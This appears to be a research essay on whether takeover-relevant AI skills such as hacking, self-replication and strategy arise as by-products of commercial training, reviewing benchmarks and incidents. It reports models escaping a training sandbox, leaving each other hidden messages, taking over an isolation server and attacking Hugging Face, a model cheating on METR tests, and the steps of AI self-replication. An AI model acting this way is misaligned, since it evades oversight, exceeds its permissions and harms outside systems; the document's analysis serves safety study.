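index = (average relative gain on other benchmarks ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100.

For other kinds of reasoning, the index was 79.6, but most of that comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench. The index uses relative gains, so benchmarks where a model starts near zero count for much more, and the ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of more than 500%. Without that benchmark, the published scores would give an index of about 15. The fine-tuned copies also reached about 69% on ACPBench even though they got worse at programming, so part of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the required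 form.

### Transfer is much stronger into some fields than others

Later experiments suggest that transfer depends heavily on which skill researchers test. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single field. In the logic problems, the model had to work out which inhabitants of an island always lie and which always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

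| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Almost any training improved mathematics scores, but puzzle scores improved much only with training on puzzles. Logic practice raised mathematics scores 94% as much as mathematics practice did, while mathematics practice raised logic scores only 12% as much as logic practice did. A transfer ratio, which divides the gain in the unpracticed field by the gain in the practiced one, would hide this difference. The ratio is 0.32 from logic to mathematics and 0.35 from mathematics to logic, because logic practice raised logic scores so much.

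Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's pre-training data included plenty of mathematics but few puzzles of these kinds. If so, reinforcement learning in one field can help in another only by bringing out knowledge the model already has. This fits Reed's point that for most tasks, the internet has few examples of people doing them.

Some of the gains may not reflect new skill. Before training, the model got only about 10% right on the four-option multiple-choice science test, where guessing would be expected to get 25%. It was probably failing to give answers in a form the grader could read. The same untrained model scored about 40% on the mathematics test in this study but 71.6% in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used different test settings.

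Yin and colleagues also trained that model on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems involved almost no programming. Its mathematics score rose only from 71.6% to 79.8%. The simplest transfer ratio, the programming gain divided by the mathematics gain, was therefore about 3. A ratio that large suggests the training mostly brought out programming skill the model already had. Training on ordinary conversations, with another model rating the replies, raised the HumanEval score nearly as much, to 82.3%.

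The gains did not come only from better formatting. Yin and colleagues examined the model's mistakes in mathematics and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to around 20%, while badly formatted answers were rare both before and after. They did not report the same check for programming.

For conversation, however, training in other fields helped much less than direct practice. On a benchmark where another model judges the quality of open-ended replies, training on mathematics raised the score from 4.3% to 29.9%, while training on 5,000 conversation prompts, with a suitable way of rating the replies, raised it to 61.2%. A model trained on 230,000 questions with checkable answers from many fields reached only 30.3%. This suggests that where transfer leaves a large gap, a modest amount of the right catch-up training may close it.

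Training in one field can also reduce skill in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. Training on a mixture of fields usually avoided this, and training on mathematics, science and logic raised the logic score to 95.4%, compared with 88.1% for logic alone. Companies train on mixtures of many tasks, so single-field experiments may understate how well skills develop together.

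### Code and games

Fewer studies test whether training on programming improves other skills, though this matters more for the overlap argument because companies train so heavily on programming. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes training models to choose the best of several proposed answers. Training on mathematics also made them better at choosing programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. One explanation in the paper is that software tests are a less reliable way to grade answers, since faulty programs can pass them.

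Training on games may carry over more broadly than training on mathematics or code. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games that showed the playing area as a grid of text symbols. The model then scored 63.5% on a separate set of reasoning problems, higher than the original model and copies trained on mathematics or code. Some of those problems are puzzles, so the games may have been the training most similar to the test. The result still shows that practice in acting and observing what happens can help with problems that involve no interaction.

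Transfer between different interactive tasks seems weaker. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained in one environment usually improved in others too, but they remained far better in the one they had trained in and sometimes got worse elsewhere. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on one multi-turn game gave limited and unreliable help with others, partly because mistakes build up from one turn to the next. This suggests that training on a few tasks might not produce a general agent, and that an AI might struggle to carry out a takeover, which would take very many steps.

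However, developers can look for the tasks that transfer best. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method that estimates, during training, whether practice in one field is changing the model in a direction that also helps in others, and uses that estimate to choose the next tasks. Companies have a reason to want this, since they would get more skills to sell from the same amount of training. If such methods work well, they would also produce more by-product skills.

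The models trained in these experiments had at most about 14 billion weights. The most advanced commercial models are much larger, and their developers train them on far more varied tasks. Greater variety probably strengthens transfer, but outside researchers can't run the experiments needed to measure how much.

### Unfamiliar environments

Epoch suggests testing for a deep general ability by finding an unusual task that models have not practised and checking whether general ability predicts success at it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to such a test. It puts a player in small interactive games without explaining the rules, so the player has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%.

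In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its records and carries out its actions. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. Only the 62.7% score can be compared with those of other companies' models.

The scores would look the same whether AI systems became much better at learning unfamiliar things in six months or OpenAI built thousands of similar games and trained the model on them. Keeping the test games secret stops a developer from training on those particular games, but not from training on the same kind of game. Similarly, a student who has worked through hundreds of past exam papers may do very well on a new one without having become better at learning new subjects.

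To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what the model practised, or compare it with a copy that never practised such games. OpenAI could do this, but outsiders can't. The next best test is to give the model a different kind of unfamiliar task. Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran Astra once on Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, and it earned 51.4% of the maximum reward. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.8% over five runs at the same settings. This suggests that Astra's improvement extends beyond ARC-AGI-3, but the evidence is a single run of one other game, which was public before OpenAI trained the model.

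In Craftax, Sol averaged 0.3% with the harness that gave it the game's original text descriptions and 11.4% with the one that laid out the same information as a grid. A model that fails an unfamiliar task may therefore have more of the necessary skill than its score reflects. Tests for dangerous skills could also understate a model's ability if the testers give it worse tools than it would have in practice.

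Even if the ARC-AGI-3 gain came entirely from targeted practice, it would show that developers can raise models' scores from almost zero to most of the available points within six months. But these games are short, restart instantly and have a clear winner, unlike a struggle with human institutions.

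## Whether hacking skill comes from coding or from practice at hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models of its time, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, the model's hacking skill was a by-product of those improvements, as the overlap argument predicts.

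Others suspect that Anthropic gave the model direct practice at hacking. Where the skill came from affects how easily companies could keep it out of their models. If practice at programming is enough, every company that sells a good coding assistant will end up with a model that can hack, even if the company gives it no practice at breaking into computers.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker still has to exploit it, which means using it to make the program do something its owner forbids. Many flaws only let an attacker crash the program, and exploiting well-protected software may require combining several flaws.

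By early 2026, AI models were good at finding security flaws. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's testers had given it ordinary analysis tools but no specialised instructions. Yet the same model almost never succeeded when it tried to write exploits by itself.

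Carlini and colleagues compared the two models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced one 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Because both models started from flaws already found, the difference is almost entirely in how well they exploit them.

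Another test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that looks for flaws by feeding software large amounts of random input. The researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 places where the projects accept input, and graded the worst crash in each run from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many at the two lowest levels (595), a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, or about one in every 700 runs.

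Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a Firefox test of 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, with some of the browser's protections removed. If the 181 successes come from those attempts, the success rate was about 72%. Almost every success used the same two flaws, so the figure mostly shows that the model could recognise the best flaws to exploit and use them reliably. When the testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Altogether it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and only occasionally.

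Two benchmarks led by university researchers provide broader evidence. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them, and no other model did so even once with the standard software. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws from many programs, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, though the ExploitBench team checked the records.

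### How far ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into an index like Epoch's general capability index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the index is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend than of how far it led GPT-5.5.

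The improvement in finding flaws is much less clear. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme included up to 100 million dollars in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them.

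The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than earlier tools.

False alarms also make Anthropic's own figures on finding flaws hard to interpret. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity estimate in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this impressive but incomplete without figures showing how many false alarms the model produced before anyone filtered its output. The same post warns that language models do best on material similar to their training data, such as popular open-source software. Most of the software in these tests is popular and open-source, so a system breaking into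 an unusual factory controller might do worse than its Firefox scores suggest.

According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. To test whether models could carry out a whole attack, the institute also built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

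At first the model could not complete a second network, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers along the way. Epoch AI notes that a stronger version later completed that network too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results show that a model can chain many steps, which is a harder test of the overlap argument than any single exploit. However, nobody was defending the networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and that whether it could attack well-defended ones is unknown.

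### The suspicion of direct practice

Shortly after the announcement, the AI researcher Beren argued on his blog that the jump probably came from reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. He thinks Mythos Preview was the first model any company had seriously trained this way. He calls the idea highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

His main reason is that hacking suits reinforcement learning almost perfectly. Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and there is a vast amount of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had sealed-off practice computers for its coding tasks. It had also spent years testing its models' hacking for safety purposes, and could have turned those tests into training tasks fairly easily.

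The new benchmarks confirm that grading can be automatic. In ExploitBench, a program checks for 16 signs of progress without any human or AI judge. ExploitGym needs an AI judge, but only to decide whether the model used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview broke in 226 times counting every route, and a developer who only wanted to train a model to break in could reward all of them. Automatic grading makes direct training feasible, but most companies could have done it, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic did.

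Beren also points out that Mythos Preview's scores improved enormously in hacking, substantially in programming and less in most other fields. In his experience, a large gain in one field usually comes from training aimed at that field, while larger models and more pre-training produce broad, modest gains.

A spike can also arise without targeted training if the task has many steps. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each has the same independent chance of success. Then

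chance of a working exploit = (chance of success at each step)²⁰.

If an exploit takes 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that is 78% reliable at each step succeeds about 0.7% of the time, while one that is 98.4% reliable succeeds about 72% of the time. A model could go from a couple of successes in several hundred attempts to success most of the time because it had become about a quarter more reliable at each step. On a task with only one or two such steps, the same improvement would look ordinary. Real exploits are not this regular, but the example shows why a jump in the final score is weaker evidence of special practice at hacking than it seems.

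General ability also improved unusually fast. Anthropic calculates a version of the capability index from its own tests, and found that its models had recently been improving at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the comparison starts. It attributes this to advances by human researchers, which fits the explanation from general improvement, but it has not said publicly what those advances were.

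An early version of the model scored close to GPT-5.5 on security benchmarks, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. If both versions came from the same pre-training, much of the hacking skill must have appeared in post-training, as Beren believes. But post-training also includes a lot of ordinary coding practice, so this doesn't show that the training tasks involved hacking.

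The two explanations partly overlap. Beren thinks a model had to be good at programming before it could learn from practice at hacking, because a model that never succeeds at an attack gets no reward to learn from. Opus 4.6 may have been good enough at programming for this. If it wrote a working Firefox exploit in about 0.7% of attempts, around one in ten groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, which is slow but enough for the model to start learning from practice.

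He also predicts that open-weight models could reach similar skill within a year if their developers built similar training tasks. His explanation would be much stronger if a fairly small open-weight model reached that level after practising attacks, while a comparable model trained only on coding stayed far behind. More models reaching that level alone would do little to test his explanation, because Cheng and colleagues also expect this within 6 to 12 months.

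### What "explicitly" leaves open

Anthropic had already trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for some security work. The company's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes its models' previous success in hacking competitions as a by-product of making useful assistants. For Sonnet 4.5, however, a small team deliberately improved the model's ability to find and repair flaws and to test simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

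Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the hacking-competition challenges in Cybench when given ten attempts at each. Sonnet 3.7, released about seven months earlier, had solved 35.9%. Sonnet 4.5 was also more likely to solve a challenge in one attempt than the larger Opus 4.1 was in ten. Many of these challenges require exploiting flaws, so training in finding and repairing flaws may have helped Sonnet 4.5 with attacks too. But it had also improved in other ways, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison with a copy that lacked this training.

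The company probably kept this training for its later models, so Mythos Preview may have had plenty of deliberate practice at finding flaws, even if nobody trained it to exploit them. The statement about not "explicitly" training it would then be accurate about exploitation, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the model had learned only from ordinary programming. Practice at finding flaws can also be very close to practice at exploiting them, because the clearest way to show that a flaw is real is to trigger it.

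The word could also cover a large mixture of training tasks that included some attacks, even if no one intended to produce a hacker. Anthropic says only that it trained the model on public text, other data sets and text written by other models, and then did substantial post-training. It does not list the tasks.

Anthropic could resolve much of this by disclosing what share of the model's practice involved security, whether any task rewarded gaining control of a program, and how many such tasks there were. It could do this without publishing the tasks.

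An ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what changes, would be better still. The company could take two copies of the model from before post-training and train one on the full set of tasks and the other on the same set with every security task replaced by an ordinary programming task of similar length and difficulty. If the second copy still wrote around 180 Firefox exploits, programming practice would be enough. If it wrote only a few, security practice would account for most of the jump. This comparison would be expensive because it repeats at least part of post-training, but it would directly measure the effect of security practice, which outside researchers can only infer from scores.

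### A model that Anthropic tried to hold back

The closest thing to such an experiment is Claude Opus 4.7, the first model Anthropic released after Project Glasswing began. Anthropic said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking skills during training, according to ITPro. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 still improved a lot at coding. The blogger TheZvi wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that its hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

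Coding improved while hacking did not, which suggests that a developer can separate the two skills. This fits poorly with the strongest version of the by-product explanation, in which any improvement in coding brings an equal improvement in hacking. But Anthropic did not say what it had tried or how much difference it made. Without a copy of Opus 4.7 trained in the normal way, we can't tell whether its hacking would have improved more.

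The model was not weak at every kind of attack, however. In a simulated test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money, it was the only Anthropic model besides Mythos Preview that could exploit one of the contracts Cheng and colleagues tried. Anthropic later described Opus 4.8 as somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most security tests when run without safeguards, but still far behind Mythos Preview. So coding and hacking skills can diverge for a while, though it is unclear how far a company could keep them apart.

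### What OpenAI has said about its own training

OpenAI has been more open about when it began training models for security. In December 2025, its *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) said that general improvements "also translate to capability jumps" in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. It described three successive jumps in performance on a set of professional hacking puzzles, each with a new programming model. Two months later, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the new model as the first that OpenAI had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities".

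Together, the two statements are probably the best public evidence for the by-product explanation. OpenAI's models got much better at hacking before the company says it started training them directly to find flaws. The earlier models may have had other security practice, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to announce direct training as new if it had already been doing it for a year.

The launch figures also allow a rough comparison of models before and after the change.

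| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work by typed command) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Hacking puzzles | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |

GPT-5.2-Codex had extra coding training but scored almost the same as GPT-5.2, and no higher on hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex then gained about ten points on the hacking puzzles while hardly improving at software repairs. It also gained 13 points at using the command line, which hackers do constantly, so the higher hacking score may not come from direct training in hacking.

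OpenAI's own documents also give conflicting accounts of the gain. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the same day, reports that the model only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional hacking puzzles and that peak performance did not change materially. On a benchmark of attacks on web applications, the model scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. If these figures are the better guide, the first round of direct training produced a much smaller gain than the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That may be because OpenAI trained the model to identify flaws, while the tests also required exploiting them.

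A model that is better at coding is not always better at hacking. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.2-Codex passed 72.7% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had passed 81.8%. The set of scenarios was small, so the difference could be partly chance.

As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the "High" level of hacking skill defined in its safety policy. A model at that level removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three main tests, but the simulated networks used in testing lacked the monitoring and defences of a protected target. They also had less of the clutter that builds up in real networks, so the best route of attack was easier to spot.

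### When security is the product

AI companies now sell security work, whatever produced their models' earlier hacking skill. OpenAI says that its Codex Security service has checked more than 30,000 collections of code since March 2026, and that human reviewers have marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. OpenAI also offers a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, and SecurityBrief UK reported that the company was opening it to more users who passed checks.

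Companies, then, train directly for the same flaw-finding skill an attacker needs, so this overlap no longer depends on coding skill carrying over to hacking. OpenAI notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from someone repairing it or from someone planning an attack.

Defenders also have reasons to pay for models that can write exploits. A company that receives reports of thousands of possible flaws has to decide which are real and which to repair first, and it can use working exploits to decide both. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits partly explains why some users saw few false alarms. In penetration testing, experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the latest models had done a year's worth of this testing in under three weeks. A developer that trained its models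 only in defensive skills would have a worse product to sell to these customers.

Staying hidden from people looking for an intruder is still the hacking skill with the least obvious source of training. Companies could start training it for defensive reasons too. The AI Security Institute plans to test models on networks with active monitoring and real-time responses, because undefended networks will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. A company could train models on a similar network, and the grader would only have to check whether the model reached its target before the simulated defenders shut it out.

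### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models used these skills outside a simulation when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, by the journalist Timothy Lee, traces the attack back to 8 May. During training, OpenAI asked a model to work on a spreadsheet that linked to files on Google Drive, but the model's practice computer blocked access to them. The model began probing the barrier and found a place where it could leave messages for other models.

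On 26 May, one model found a way onto the internet and shared it with the others. A month later, another took control of the server that was supposed to keep them isolated. OpenAI's staff noticed only when the models' activity crashed that server about a week afterwards. Their repairs did not keep the models out for long, and the models then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to ExploitGym. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, but OpenAI took several more days to realise that its own models were responsible.

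The episode is better evidence of skill than the simulated networks, because the target was real and had defenders, though the defenders eventually won. The models had gone unnoticed inside OpenAI for nearly two months, but that seems due more to how little anyone was watching than to their skill at hiding, since they were careless enough to overload a server until it crashed.

Anthropic disclosed three earlier attacks by its own models, and Meta disclosed one. In a safety test at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent a malicious update to a real open-source project, whose owner spotted and rejected it. Understanding AI notes that many of these models were running without their usual safeguards.

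### Whether training rewarded hacking by accident

Lee also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have accidentally trained their models to become better at hacking. This could happen if a grader checks only the finished work. Suppose a model cannot complete a task like the spreadsheet without files it is not allowed to reach, and one of 16 attempts gets around the barrier, fetches the files and completes the spreadsheet. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 1/16, or about 0.06. Subtracting that average gives the successful attempt a credit of about +0.94 and each of the others about −0.06. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what the successful attempt did, including the break-in.

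Tasks that are impossible by honest means would therefore be the worst ones to include by mistake, because a model can get reward on them only by breaking the rules. OpenAI's models encountered such tasks in training, which makes Lee's suggestion plausible, but we don't know whether the attempts that broke the rules got higher rewards. If the models spent their time attacking the server and never finished the spreadsheet, training would not have reinforced the attacks.

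The models' growing success between May and July doesn't settle this either. They were leaving one another messages with passwords and techniques, so later attempts could have gone better because the models had read those messages, even if training had not changed them. OpenAI could check whether training contributed by comparing the rewards for attempts that tampered with the barrier and attempts that did not. It could also give the models from before and after this period the same hacking tests, without access to the messages.

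Accidental training can't explain all of the OpenAI models' hacking ability, because a model must already be able to break in occasionally before it can be rewarded for it. It may not explain Mythos Preview's ability either, since Anthropic trained that model separately and announced it a month before the spreadsheet incident. But it shows that practice at hacking could produce a hacker even when the company truthfully says it didn't set out to train one. Leaving security tasks out of training would not be enough to prevent this. The company would also have to secure its practice computers, remove impossible tasks and check how its models earn their rewards, and each of these becomes harder as the models get better at finding flaws.

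### Copying itself to another machine

Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to another computer and keeps running there, is closer to takeover than the tasks in most hacking tests. Models' success rate in the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

Much of the work is ordinary server administration. To copy itself, a system would have to rent a machine, move large files to it, install software and restart the program if it fails, just as someone who runs a website does. Companies want coding agents that can do all of this without help. The skill could therefore grow without anyone training for it, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove it without making the product worse.

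Other parts have less to do with a system administrator's job. The system would need to obtain its own weights, which companies have strong reasons to guard. It would also have to pay for machines, get past checks on who is renting them, and keep running after someone noticed. If the 60% is an average over separate parts, the chance of completing all of them would be much lower, about 8% with five independent parts and one attempt at each. Commercial training is likely to raise the chance of success, because customers want agents that complete long jobs on servers reliably. It is less certain to improve the parts that depend on deceiving or outlasting people.

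## Strategic planning, persuasion and coordination

Most people would class deceiving or outlasting an opponent as strategy rather than hacking. Strategy is the hardest skill to test on the lists of what AI would need for a takeover, because real contests can take years and nobody can rerun them. Researchers can still test parts of it, such as the ability to complete long tasks, predict events, persuade people, deal with opponents and coordinate other agents.

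### Strategy as the milestone that matters

The forum essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that people are watching for the wrong milestones in AI. "Artificial general intelligence" and "full automation of the labour force" do not specify which skills would allow AI systems to take control. The essay proposes watching instead for strategically superhuman agents, AI agents that would outdo the most capable human groups at strategic action in the real world. Its examples of capable humans are world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, who can predict what people will do, build coalitions, and gather resources over years while adjusting their plans.

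The essay claims that AI agents won't pose existential risks until they reach human level at strategy, and that they probably will soon after. Being bad at other things would not make such an agent safe, since an agent that can't solve a Rubik's Cube by hand can pay a person to do it. In principle, a system could become extremely good at AI research but remain poor at strategy, because it would have to learn about people almost entirely without dealing with them. The essay doesn't present this as plausible.

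The definition covers an agent's position as well as its skill. A brilliant planner running on a laptop with no money is not strategically superhuman by this definition, because it can't match what the best human groups can do. This makes the milestone awkward for judging what training produces, since a company could get a system to meet it by giving the system a large budget, without improving its skills.

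Readers of the essay also objected that human groups will use AI as well, so the standard AI agents must meet will rise as the tools improve, and the agents may never reach it. The author agreed this was possible but expected AI agents to be able to use most of the same tools. One commenter guessed that the first agents with good strategic reasoning would have only a limited advantage over people using other AI systems, though an agent with 10 billion dollars could still do a fair amount of damage.

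### Long tasks

Companies train heavily for long tasks because customers want agents that can finish whole projects. The best-known measurements of this ability are METR's time horizons. METR estimates each one by fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes skilled people. Most of the 50% horizons below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the Mythos Preview figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

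| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's time horizon estimates depend on which tasks it uses. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from about 137 minutes to 214 minutes in January 2026, when it used a larger set of tasks. METR corrected an error in its calculations that March.

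*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, calculates a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The newest time-horizon figures are very uncertain because METR is running out of hard tasks. Its interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR (2026) could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Depending on how METR counts the cheating attempts, the horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours.

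A 50% chance of success would also be far too low for most steps of a takeover. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A curve of the kind METR uses can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k).

The two horizons imply that k is about 0.58. On this curve, the model would have about a 21% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, but it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less. The seven-second figure is an extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

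Failures also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a system could tell in advance which tasks it would fail, it could plan around them and succeed much more often than it does on average.

METR's tasks are mostly technical, with instructions clear enough for a program to grade the result. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a wider set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Some skills were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report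 by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is some of the best evidence that practice on checkable tasks does not always produce good judgement on other tasks. Choosing a strategy is much more like choosing which test is worth building than like fixing a bug. But to know how far the models are behind human researchers, we would also need to know how many of the researchers' designs METR's staff would find useful.

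Success rates on real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks that AI can complete. That seems right about the level of performance, but OpenAI's figures were only 23% and 13% in March, so performance on real tasks was also improving quickly.

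### Running a business

A business has to plan ahead while dealing with customers and suppliers who have their own interests. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model found suppliers and took requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Newer models did better in a later phase, but people could still talk them into bad deals.

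Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for many simulated months. In the first tests, the best models sometimes earned more than a person doing the same job. In other attempts, the same models misunderstood when a delivery would arrive and never recovered, and one tried to report a routine daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Later models have earned much more.

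Profit is easy to grade, so companies could train on simulations like this one. But a simulation may leave out real people who enjoy testing what the model will agree to, and the shop's losses came partly from such people. The model's training to be helpful may also explain some of its generosity. If so, the generosity reflects an inclination as well as a lack of skill, and a model with different inclinations might bargain harder.

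### Forecasting

A strategist has to predict how events will turn out, and a program can grade predictions once the events have happened. A common grade is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. The expected score for answering 70% is

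0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

Answering 90% would give an expected score of 0.25, so exaggerating makes the score worse. Developers also don't have to wait for new events. They can give a system only the information available on a past date, see what it predicts, and rerun the question with different instructions as often as they like.

AI forecasting improved faster in 2026 than Metaculus, one of the main platforms that track it, had projected. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that professional forecasters were still ahead and that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won its seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil, the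 spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

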